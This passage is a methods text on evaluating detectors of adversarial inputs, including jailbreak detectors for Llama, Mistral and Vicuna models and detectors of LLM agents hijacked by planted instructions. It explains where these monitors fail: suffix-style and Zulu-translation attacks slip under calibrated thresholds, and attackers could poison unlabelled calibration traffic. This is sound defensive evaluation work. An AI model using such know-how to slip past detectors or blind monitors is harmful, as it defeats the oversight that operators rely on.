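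MTK's mean AUROC of 0.962 is the highest for any detector on any of the four models, but at the 1% threshold it catches an average of only 17% of the attacks in each family. The linear probe has a lower AUROC but catches more than twice as many. Its mean TPR of 0.416 is the highest for any of the four internal detectors at that threshold on any model. These means weight each family equally, although the smallest has 19 prompts and most have 500.

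On SAA, MTK ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random benign prompt 91.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.918), but at the chosen threshold it catches only one attack in 500. That threshold was meant to give an FPR of 5% and flagged 3.2% of the benign test prompts. If the scores of both groups were normal with equal SDs, this AUROC would correspond to a TPR of about 0.63 at an FPR of 5% and about 0.55 at 3.2%.

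SAA is an extreme case but not the only one. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 0.20 on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Nine still did when SAA was excluded, eight of them on a family that translates harmful requests into Zulu. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.902 for the Zulu prompts but flagged only 3.4% of them at this threshold. It flagged 5.4% of the benign prompts, so it did worse than random flagging would have.

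The attackers in this test did not adapt to the detectors, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the detectors work. Some results also depend on the implementation. GradSafe's published version covers only Llama-2, so Tehabsim and colleagues adapted it to the other models. They also adapted HiddenDetect, and they warn against reading their table as a ranking of detectors.

### The histogram behind a sudden rise

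On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. With 500 benign test prompts, these FPRs correspond to 27 and 38 flagged prompts. Moving from the first threshold to the second therefore catches 443 more of the 500 attacks and flags only 11 more benign prompts.

With the sign reversed so that low scores are suspicious, the histogram must show a tall, narrow spike of attack scores in the lower tail of the clean distribution. About 5% of the clean scores lie to the left of the spike and more than 92% to the right, which explains the AUROC of 0.942. But a threshold for an FPR of 5% falls just to the left of the spike, so it misses the attacks there.

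We can reproduce the effect with normal distributions. If the clean scores have a mean of 0.70 and an SD of 0.10, and the attacks have a mean of 0.55 and an SD of 0.005, the AUROC is 0.933. Raising the threshold from 0.536 to 0.559 increases the FPR from 5% to 8% and the share of attacks caught from 0.2% to 97%. This is an extreme version of the earlier case in which the clean SD is larger than the adversarial SD.

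The spike may be so narrow because the published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the added characters. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the added characters, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%. The repeated request is therefore not the main cause, and the added characters seem to move the prompts out of the flagged region.

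At each layer, MTK finds the benign reference prompts nearest to the new prompt and counts how many malicious reference prompts are even nearer. It flags prompts whose counts deviate from the usual benign pattern in any direction. On three of the four models, these counts were lower for SAA prompts than for ordinary benign prompts. The SAA prompts' pattern is unusual, but on Llama-2 about one in twenty real user prompts deviate even more from the usual benign pattern.

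### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

A low TPR can have two causes, and Tehabsim and colleagues use the AUROC to distinguish them. One is a ranking failure, in which the score ranks attacks below clean inputs or barely separates the two. The linear probe on Llama-3, for example, has an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA. HiddenDetect's 0.090 on the same model is worse than guessing, because a random benign prompt scores as more suspicious than a random SAA prompt in 91% of pairs. Reversing the score's sign would fix the ranking for SAA but spoil it for attack families that HiddenDetect ranks correctly. Neither detector can catch most SAA prompts at any tolerable FPR, so the operator needs a different score.

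In an operating-point failure, the detector mostly ranks attacks and clean inputs in the right order, but the attacks fall on the wrong side of the threshold set by the operator's limit on false alarms. MTK's result for SAA on Llama-3 is an example. A looser threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.918 guarantees that the detector catches at least half of the attacks at an FPR of 16.4%. If the attack scores form a spike, as they do on Llama-2, an FPR of about 8% might be enough to catch most of them.

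A change to the detector can also move the spike. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, refitted the detector and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.002 to 1.000. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary malicious ones left it at 0.002, so the SAA-like content caused the increase. The mean TPR for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727, a drop many operators would accept. On Mistral, however, the replacement lowered the TPR for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and that for the other families from 0.472 to 0.095. Because a change meant to improve detection of one family can sharply lower the TPR for others, the evaluator has to redraw all the curves after changing the detector.

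### The argument for reporting low false-positive rates

The best-known argument against relying on the AUROC in security comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) studies attacks that try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Such an attack is a detector that scores each example, and the examples from the training data are the positives.

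The simplest test of whether an example was in a model's training data relies on models tending to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, its balanced accuracy was 60%. But for the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0. It was good only at recognizing images that had not been in the training data, since all of the 1% with the largest errors were new.

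Carlini and colleagues object that balanced accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally serious, while an attacker who wants to extract training data can tolerate missed examples but not false positives. They also object to the AUROC because it averages over all FPRs, and those above 50% are useless in practice but contribute more than half of the area. An attack that identified 0.1% of the training examples with certainty and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC barely above 0.5, although it would seriously breach the privacy of the people concerned. They recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and summarizing it with the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

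A comparison of published attacks shows that their ranking depends on the measure used. An attack by Long and colleagues had a lower balanced accuracy than the simplest attack (53.5% versus 59.4%), but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 2.2% of the training images, while the simplest attack identified none.

The objection to averaging over high FPRs applies fully to detectors of adversarial inputs, because clean inputs usually far outnumber attacks and operators therefore need low FPRs. But a few certain hits, which are enough for someone attacking privacy, are not enough for a detector. A jailbreak detector that catches 2% of jailbreaks with certainty still lets 98% through, so its TPR at the chosen FPR has to be high as well as better than chance.

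Detectors of machine-written text show the same reversals. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin et al., 2026) compares several of them on texts by eleven language models. RADAR and Binoculars had similar AUROCs (0.828 and 0.841), but at an FPR of 0.1%, RADAR caught 0.9% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars caught 35.8%. On texts by one of the models, MPT, the detector FourierGPT had a much higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.842 versus 0.575), but at the same FPR it caught only 8.6% of the texts, while Binoculars caught 19.8%. Binoculars must therefore separate about a fifth of the MPT texts almost perfectly from human-written text. For its overall AUROC to be 0.575, the other four fifths must have an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

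### Partial AUROC

The partial AUROC is the area under the curve over a limited range of FPRs, usually from 0 to some maximum β. With the twenty scores and β = 0.1, the range covers only the first column, which is 0.1 wide and 0.6 high, so the area is 0.06.

That number is hard to interpret because even a perfect detector could only reach 0.1. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, divide the area by β, which gives 0.60, the average TPR over FPRs from 0 to 10%. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* gets the same value by counting pairs, using only the most suspicious tenth of the clean inputs. In the example, that tenth is the single input at 0.52, and six of the ten attacks score below it.

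On this scale, random flagging gives β/2, or 0.05, instead of the familiar 0.5. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a formula that restores the usual reading:

standardized partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

Random flagging then scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and the example scores 0.79. The same curve can have a partial AUROC of 0.06, 0.60 or 0.79 depending on the formula, so a paper has to state both the formula and β.

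A partial AUROC depends less on a single point of the curve than the TPR at one FPR does, but the two can lead to different conclusions. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of one person's readings of CT scans with and without the patient's history. The difference in TPR was statistically significant at an FPR of 10%, but the difference in partial area between FPRs of 0 and 10% was not. An operator who knows the tolerable FPR should look at the TPR at that FPR. A partial AUROC is more useful if only an upper limit is known, and β should be that limit. With β = 0.1, much of the area comes from FPRs that are too high for an operator with a limit of 1%.

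### How to present the curve

The low FPRs, like the clean tail of the histogram, should be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Škvára and colleagues note that such axes are common in security, and report that antivirus developers tolerate FPRs of at most about 0.01%. The example has ten clean inputs, so the lowest FPR above zero is 10%, and the curve cannot be used to estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

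Carlini and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale for the TPR, because identifying even a few people matters in their setting. For a detector, a linear TPR axis is usually better, since the difference between catching 50% and 90% of attacks looks small on a logarithmic one. A logarithmic FPR axis weights each TPR by 1/FPR, so the area under the curve is no longer the AUROC. Škvára and colleagues use the same weighting to define a weighted AUC that favours detectors that work at low FPRs, though they note that it is not easy to rescale to between 0 and 1.

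As with the histograms, each attack family needs its own curve. Windowed perplexity has a mean AUROC of 0.595 on Llama-3, little better than chance, but it catches every SAA prompt that MTK misses at the 5% threshold. An operator could see from separate curves that the two detectors complement each other. If a detector uses randomly chosen reference data, the plot should also include curves for several draws. On Mistral, MTK's TPR for SAA varied from 0 to 1 when Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the reference prompts.

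The evaluator should mark a few thresholds on each curve, especially the one proposed for use, and report the TPRs at FPRs chosen before the test, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. If a threshold was set on other data, the evaluator should report its actual FPR on the test inputs next to the intended one. For example, MTK's TPR of 0.002 on Llama-3 is easier to judge if readers know the FPR was 3.2%, not the intended 5%.

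A confidence interval for the TPR at a fixed FPR has to account for sampling uncertainty in both the clean inputs and the attacks. MTK detects 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama-2, and an interval based only on the 500 attacks would run from about 9 to 14%. But 27 of the 500 benign prompts were flagged, which is compatible with a true FPR from 3.7 to 7.7%, and the TPR climbs to 100% within that range. A different sample of benign prompts could plausibly have put the 5% threshold on the other side of the spike. The simplest remedy is a bootstrap. The evaluator resamples the clean inputs and the attacks separately, with replacement, finds the threshold for the target FPR, records the TPR, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the TPRs form the interval. Versions of the same original input have to stay together in each draw.

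### The case for keeping the AUROC

The AUROC needs no threshold, so researchers can use it before they know where a detector will run or how many false alarms its operator will accept. It is reasonable for comparing the layers of a network or several versions of a score, and it shows whether a poor TPR comes from the ranking or from the operating point. Škvára and colleagues acknowledge these advantages, though they question using the AUROC to choose a detector. They also found that every measure based on known anomalies, including those for low FPRs, became uninformative when the test anomalies differed from those used to choose the detector. Replacing the AUROC with the TPR at an FPR of 1% therefore doesn't help if the evaluator tested different attack families from those the detector will face.

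The AUROC is also more stable in small samples because it uses every pair of clean and adversarial scores. If the lowest of the ten clean scores were 0.30 instead of 0.52, the TPR at an FPR of 0 would drop from 0.6 to 0.1, while the AUROC would only fall from 0.89 to 0.84. Whether the drop in the TPR is a real warning or an accident of sampling depends on how often clean inputs score that low, and ten clean inputs are too few to tell whether it is one in ten or one in a thousand. The AUROC is therefore more reliable than the TPR at this sample size, even though it measures something less useful.

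## Choosing the threshold and testing it on new inputs

An ROC curve shows every operating point a detector can reach, but a detector in use runs at only one. Researchers have chosen thresholds for published detectors by several different rules, which can give very different error rates from the same scores.

### Six rules applied to twenty scores

For the ten clean inputs and ten attacks in the hand-drawn ROC curve, six common rules give these results:

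| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest TPR minus FPR | 0.50, 0.58, 0.65 or 0.69 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Nearest point to perfect detection | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Equal error rates | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average adversarial score | 0.485 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clean mean minus two SDs | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clean quantile for an FPR of 10% | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first rule leaves four thresholds tied, because J treats a percentage point of false alarms as exactly as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. Few operators would agree. If π is the prevalence (the share of attacks among all inputs), c_m the cost of a missed attack and c_f the cost of a false alarm, the average cost per input is

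π × c_m × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_f × FPR

The threshold with the largest J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is certain to minimize expected loss only if π × c_m equals (1 − π) × c_f, where π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, c_m is the loss from a missed attack, and c_f is the loss from a false alarm. If 1% of inputs are adversarial, a missed attack would have to be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

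Perfect detection is the top left corner of the ROC plot, where the FPR is 0 and the TPR is 1. The squared distance from that corner is FPR² + (1 − TPR)². For the four tied thresholds it is 0.16, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.10, so the threshold of 0.65 is closest. The equal-error rule, common in speaker and face recognition, sets the threshold where the FPR equals the share of missed attacks. That threshold is also 0.65 here.

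If clean and adversarial scores are normal with the same SD, all three rules choose the midpoint between the means. With unequal SDs, they choose different thresholds. For clean scores with mean 0.70 and SD 0.05 and adversarial scores with mean 0.40 and SD 0.20, the FPR is 2.6% at the largest J, about 6% at the nearest point and 11.5% at equal error rates. None of the rules takes the operator's maximum acceptable FPR as an input.

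These three rules also need attacked inputs, so the threshold depends on which attacks the evaluator used. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, compare a classifier's output for an image with its output for a compressed copy and treat a large difference as suspicious. To set the threshold, they attack a set of clean images with any method or mixture of methods, draw the ROC curve and take the point nearest the top-left corner. On handwritten digits, their AUROC ranged from 57% to 96%, depending on the attack and its strength. With curves that differ so much, the nearest point probably varies too. The paper reports no error rates at the chosen thresholds.

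Their ROC curves also count a clean image as a positive if the classifier mislabels it. Their ImageNet classifier is 73.4% accurate, so the false positive rate on ImageNet leaves out roughly a quarter of the clean images. An operator who regards every flagged clean image as a false alarm needs the rate over all clean images.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) proposes the average adversarial score as a simple threshold. Its detector scores images with a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and flags those that score below the threshold. If the adversarial scores are symmetric around their average, the detector misses half the attacks. In the example, this threshold catches five of the ten attacks, while a threshold of 0.50 would catch six without any false alarms. The paper also mentions other kinds of average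 that lie closer to the highest adversarial score and would catch more attacks.

They argue that any attack method can be used to estimate the threshold, because different attacks that land in the same region get similar scores. But they also found that attacks that reduce the classifier's accuracy more tend to score lower. A threshold estimated from one of these attacks would then be too low for milder ones and miss more than half of them.

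### Why two standard deviations can mean 2% or 20%

A threshold set at a multiple of the standard deviation below the mean clean score can be calculated from clean inputs alone. If clean scores are normally distributed, the false positive rate is predictable, and a threshold two standard deviations below the mean flags 2.3% of clean inputs. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%. The rate can come close to that limit if, for example, 19% of clean inputs score 0.49 and 81% score 0.75. The mean is then about 0.70 and the standard deviation about 0.10, so the threshold is just under 0.50 and the detector flags 19% of clean inputs.

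SD rules can also flag too many clean inputs when the distribution has a more ordinary shape. Cosines often cluster near 1, with a long tail of lower values. If the distance from 1 follows an exponential distribution, the two-SD rule flags 5% of clean inputs. A three-SD rule flags 1.8%, about 14 times the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, used the rule on medical images. They added random noise to each image and measured how much the model's prediction changed, since a large change suggests an attack. They recommended choosing the threshold by hand for each model, but offered twice the SD of the clean changes as an approximation, because about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two SDs of the mean. Across three models, three image sets and four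 attacks, the FPR ranged from 0.9% to 5.9% and averaged 3.0%.

That is tolerable on average, but an operator who needs a 1% FPR cannot get it from this rule without knowing the distribution. The FPR also varied between attacks, although it should have stayed nearly constant because attacks do not change the clean images. For one model on chest X-rays, it was 5.2% in the test with one attack and 2.0% with another. Fresh noise or a different selection of clean images in each test may explain the variation.

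An evaluator with enough clean scores to estimate a standard deviation can usually set the threshold directly from those scores, without assuming a normal distribution. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *MDD* for a system that recognizes speakers by voice. Their detector rebuilds each recording with a generative model, measures how much the speaker-matching score changes, and flags the recording if the change exceeds a threshold. They choose the smallest threshold that keeps the share of clean recordings flagged within a target.

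With target FPRs of 10% and 5%, MDD caught 98.0% and 96.9% of the attacked recordings. Fixing the FPR also allows a fair comparison with other detectors. At 5%, an earlier detector caught 71.7%, and three based on audio compression caught between 45.4% and 65.8%. All these figures are for one attack method. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they tested MDD on the same clean recordings they used to set the threshold. If they did, the FPR matched its target by construction, and nobody has measured it on new recordings.

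### A procedure for setting and testing the threshold

1. Decide how many false alarms are tolerable before looking at any results. If an online shop receives 20,000 product photographs a day and its staff can check 200, the limit is an FPR of 1%.
2. Divide the clean inputs into three sets and keep all versions of one original in the same set. The reference set serves to build the detector, for example its class centres or stored prompts. The calibration set serves only to choose the threshold, and the test set only to measure the result.
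3. Score the calibration set and take the quantile that matches the limit. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 1%, this is the tenth-lowest score.
4. Freeze the threshold together with everything that affects the scores, including the reference set, the preprocessing and the version of the model. After a change to any of these, return to step 3.
5. Score the test set once. Report the FPR that the threshold really gives, overall and for the difficult clean inputs, and the TPR for each attack family.

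The evaluator uses attacks only in the last step, so the threshold doesn't depend on which attacks they could think of. The TPR still depends on the attacks used, and adaptive attacks can lower it.

An evaluator who tries several thresholds on the test set and keeps the best one tends to overestimate how well the detector will work on new inputs. With 100 clean inputs and 100 attacks, a detector whose scores are pure noise reaches an average J of about 0.08 at the threshold that works best on that sample. On new inputs, the same threshold has an expected J of 0.

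Coarse scores may make the target FPR unreachable. If a language model rates prompts from 1 to 10, and 0.4% of clean prompts get a 1 and another 3% get a 2, no threshold gives an FPR between 0.4% and 3.4%. For a target in that range, the evaluator has to accept the threshold with the 0.4% FPR or use a finer score, such as the probability the model assigns to each rating.

### How far the true false-positive rate can be from its target

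The calibration set is a sample, so the FPR over all clean inputs will differ somewhat from the target. We can calculate by how much without knowing the shape of the score distribution.

Replace each clean score with the share of all clean inputs that score lower. If ties are rare, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. A threshold at the k-th lowest of n calibration scores has a true FPR equal to the k-th lowest of n such shares. That quantity follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1:

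FPR ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1)

Its average is k / (n + 1). The same probabilities come from a simple count, because the true FPR is at most p exactly when at least k of the n calibration inputs belong to the lowest-scoring share p of the population. For a target of 1%, the ranges are:

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | 95% range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | lowest score | 0.03 to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th-lowest score | 0.5 to 1.7% |
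| 10,000 | 100th-lowest score | 0.8 to 1.2% |

When 1,000 clean inputs are used to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the true FPR exceeds 1% in about 46% of cases. If 1% is a hard limit, the operator needs a lower threshold. Using the fifth-lowest of the 1,000 scores keeps the true FPR within 1% with a probability of 97%, but detects fewer adversarial inputs. If scores are normally distributed with an SD of 0.10 and means of 0.70 for clean inputs and 0.40 for adversarial ones, the true positive rate falls from 75% to about 66%. At least 299 clean inputs are needed for 95% confidence that the true FPR is within 1%, and with exactly 299, the threshold has to be the lowest score.

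The calculation assumes that the calibration inputs are independent and come from the same population as later traffic. A thousand photographs from twenty sellers provide far less independent information than a thousand photographs each from a different seller.

The test set then measures how the frozen threshold performs on new inputs, but this measurement has its own sampling error. Ten false alarms among 1,000 clean test inputs give a 95% confidence interval for the FPR of about 0.5 to 1.8%. Even zero false alarms among 1,000 inputs would be consistent with an FPR of about 0.3%, because a detector with that FPR has a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of raising none. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean inputs without a false alarm.

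Detection rates for single attack families are often less certain than the FPR, because each family contains few attacks. If the detector catches 45 of the 50 attacks in a family, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR on that family is 78% to 97%.

### A threshold set on the detector's own fitting data

Using the same clean inputs for the reference and calibration sets reduces the number needed, but it can make the threshold unreliable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied images changed so heavily that people can no longer recognize them, although the classifier keeps its original label. One of the study's detectors measures the Mahalanobis distance between an image's vector and the clean images of a class, estimating the spread separately for each class.

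When the threshold was set on the same images used to fit those estimates, the detector flagged every adaptive attack and seemed robust. However, it caught the attacks because it flagged most inputs, including 77% of other clean images. When Borji set the threshold on separate clean images, the FPR fell to 4%, but all the adaptive attacks got through.

Fitted averages and spreads match the fitting data too closely, so those data look less suspicious than new data. The effect can be large when the vectors have many entries and there are few fitting examples. For normally distributed vectors with 100 entries and 200 fitting examples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 99.5 for the fitting examples but about 204 for new examples from the same population. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting examples is about 116 and would flag more than 99% of new clean inputs.

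A reader can suspect this error whenever a paper reports a detection rate near 100% against adaptive attacks but no FPR measured on separate clean inputs. A detector that compares each input with stored examples can have the same problem, because a stored example is its own nearest neighbour.

### Curated prompts and real users

A threshold set on separate calibration inputs can still be unreliable if those inputs differ from real traffic. In their study of jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied these thresholds to 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users.

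On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5% for Llama-2. On ToxicChat, it was 23.6% for Llama-2, 11.6% for Llama-3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna. An operator who expected one false alarm in 20 benign prompts would have had about one in four with Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. The linear probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three.

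Some excess could be chance, because 200 prompts is a small sample. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that sampling error alone would push the measured FPR above about 9% only 5% of the time. The Beta distribution for the tenth most extreme of 200 scores gives a bound of about 8%, and sampling error in the test prompts plausibly accounts for the difference between the two figures. All of MTK's results are above the 9% bound, while GradSafe's 7.8% on Llama-2 is below it.

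Further tests ruled out some other explanations. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower FPRs than the Dolly thresholds did, so the size of the calibration set was not the main problem. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave FPRs above the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

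For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason is that their benign reference data include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore score as especially ordinary, and the threshold ends up too close to the scores of ordinary inputs. This is a milder form of the error in Borji's experiment, because the prompts differ but come from the same source. The reference data can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no such reference set and its FPR on ToxicChat was still between 12.2 and 17.4%.

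Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the separate 500. These are four of the results, with detection rates averaged over the twelve attack families:

| Detector and model | FPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
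| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

Recalibration brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2 and 5.4% on the four models, but it also sharply reduced detection, which fell by almost 40 percentage points on Llama-2. Moving the threshold does not change the ROC curve, so the detector itself had not become worse. The earlier 96.5% detection rate came with an FPR of nearly 24%, which a test on Dolly prompts alone would not have shown. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the Dolly threshold had been stricter than intended, so recalibration raised both its detection rate and its FPR.

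Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat, and vice versa, than thresholds set on Dolly did, though they did not transfer exactly. An operator with no traffic yet can reasonably start with prompts from real users of another product, but should recalibrate once it has its own traffic.

A threshold can fail on new inputs even when the detector still mostly ranks adversarial inputs above clean ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. They trained the detectors on four areas of work, such as email and banking, and tested them on a fifth, leaving out each area in turn. One detector, their reimplementation of a published design, still had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959 in the unseen areas.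 But its FPR rose from 0.1% when trained on all five areas to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the unseen areas, and its TPR fell to 34.5% and 62.0% in the other two. The scores as a whole had shifted up in some areas and down in others, while the threshold stayed the same.

New traffic usually comes without labels, which limits what recalibration can do. Abbasi and colleagues tried setting the threshold on 200 unlabelled records from the new area so that the detector raised as many alerts as before. This controls the workload but doesn't ensure that the alerts fall on the right inputs. The method lowered a simple detector's average FPR in the new areas from 50–72% to 22–31%. With a second detector and an assumed attack share of 2%, the TPR fell to 12–27%.

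Unlabelled traffic may also contain attacks. An operator who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% might set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of 1,000 calibration scores. If the ten lowest scores all come from unnoticed attacks, this threshold flags no clean calibration inputs. The detector then raises far fewer false alarms than the operator was willing to accept, and misses attacks it could have caught. An attacker who can send inputs during calibration could cause this deliberately. Checking the lowest-scoring inputs for attacks is therefore especially important here. At a 1% limit, that means checking a few dozen inputs out of 1,000.

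### How many alerts are real attacks

People who handle alerts want to know how likely an alert is to be a real attack. This probability is the precision, and it depends on the prevalence as well as on the two error rates. By Bayes' rule,

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are attacks and raise an alert, and the denominator is the share that raise an alert.

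In the study of hijacked agents, one detector combines counts of the tools an agent used with ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its AUROC is 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, and on the test data it had a TPR of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. For 10,000 sessions, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | Hijacked sessions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
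|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,855 | 960 | 80% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 771 | 1,728 | 31% |
| 2% | 200 | 154 | 1,882 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 1,918 | 0.4% |

About half of the sessions in the test were hijacked, so precision computed directly from it would have been about 80%. With the same detector and threshold, there are 12 false alerts for every correct one at a prevalence of 2%, and about 250 at 0.1%. Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that contained both kinds of session, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

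Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000). When intrusions are rare, even a small FPR produces mostly false alerts, because harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions. Raising the TPR helps little, since it cannot exceed 100%.

Rearranging Bayes' rule shows what FPR an operator needs. For at least half of the alerts to be real,

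FPR ≤ TPR × π / (1 − π)

With a TPR of 77.1%, the FPR must be at most 1.6% at a prevalence of 2%, and at most 0.08% at a prevalence of 0.1%. So when attacks are rare, the FPR has to be slightly lower than the prevalence. Because the prevalence is seldom known, whoever sets the tolerable FPR in the first step of the procedure should do this calculation with a pessimistic guess.

The rule that Abbasi and colleagues used fixes the TPR but doesn't limit the FPR, which was 28.4, 19.2, 4.5 and 0% for four of their detectors. The detector with an FPR of 4.5% has an AUROC of 0.936, which doesn't look much better than 0.879. But at 2% prevalence its precision is 23.8%, three times that of the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, even though it catches fewer of the hijacked sessions (68.2%).

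The detector with an FPR of 0% uses word frequencies and flagged none of the 825 clean sessions. Its precision in the test is therefore 100% at any prevalence, but the 95% interval for the FPR extends to 0.45%. With an FPR that high and the detector's TPR of 76.3%, precision could be as low as 15% at a prevalence of 0.1%. A more basic problem is that the sessions were synthetic, and the detector seems to have learned the wording that the generator used for each type. On recordings of real agent runs, its AUROC for hijacked sessions was 0.520, barely better than chance.

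Precision also depends on which clean inputs the detector receives. The detector in the table flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A published precision therefore means little without the prevalence and the mix of clean inputs. The TPR and the FPR for each type of clean session are more useful, because readers can put them into the formula with their own prevalence and mix.

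A detector with low precision can still be useful. If an alert only triggers a second automatic check, false alerts may do little harm. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the hijacked sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the clean ones. If 2% of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, the detector in the table flags about 15 hijacked sessions and 188 clean ones. The second check then confirms about 14 of the hijacked sessions and 2 of the clean ones. Precision rises from 7.6% to 88%, while the share of hijacked sessions caught falls from 77% to 69%.

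This calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to err on clean sessions that the first one flagged than on other clean sessions, which is probably too optimistic. Three of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged the difficult clean sessions more often than the ordinary ones, so they tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of input. The evaluator has to run both checks on the same test set and measure the error rates of the combination directly.
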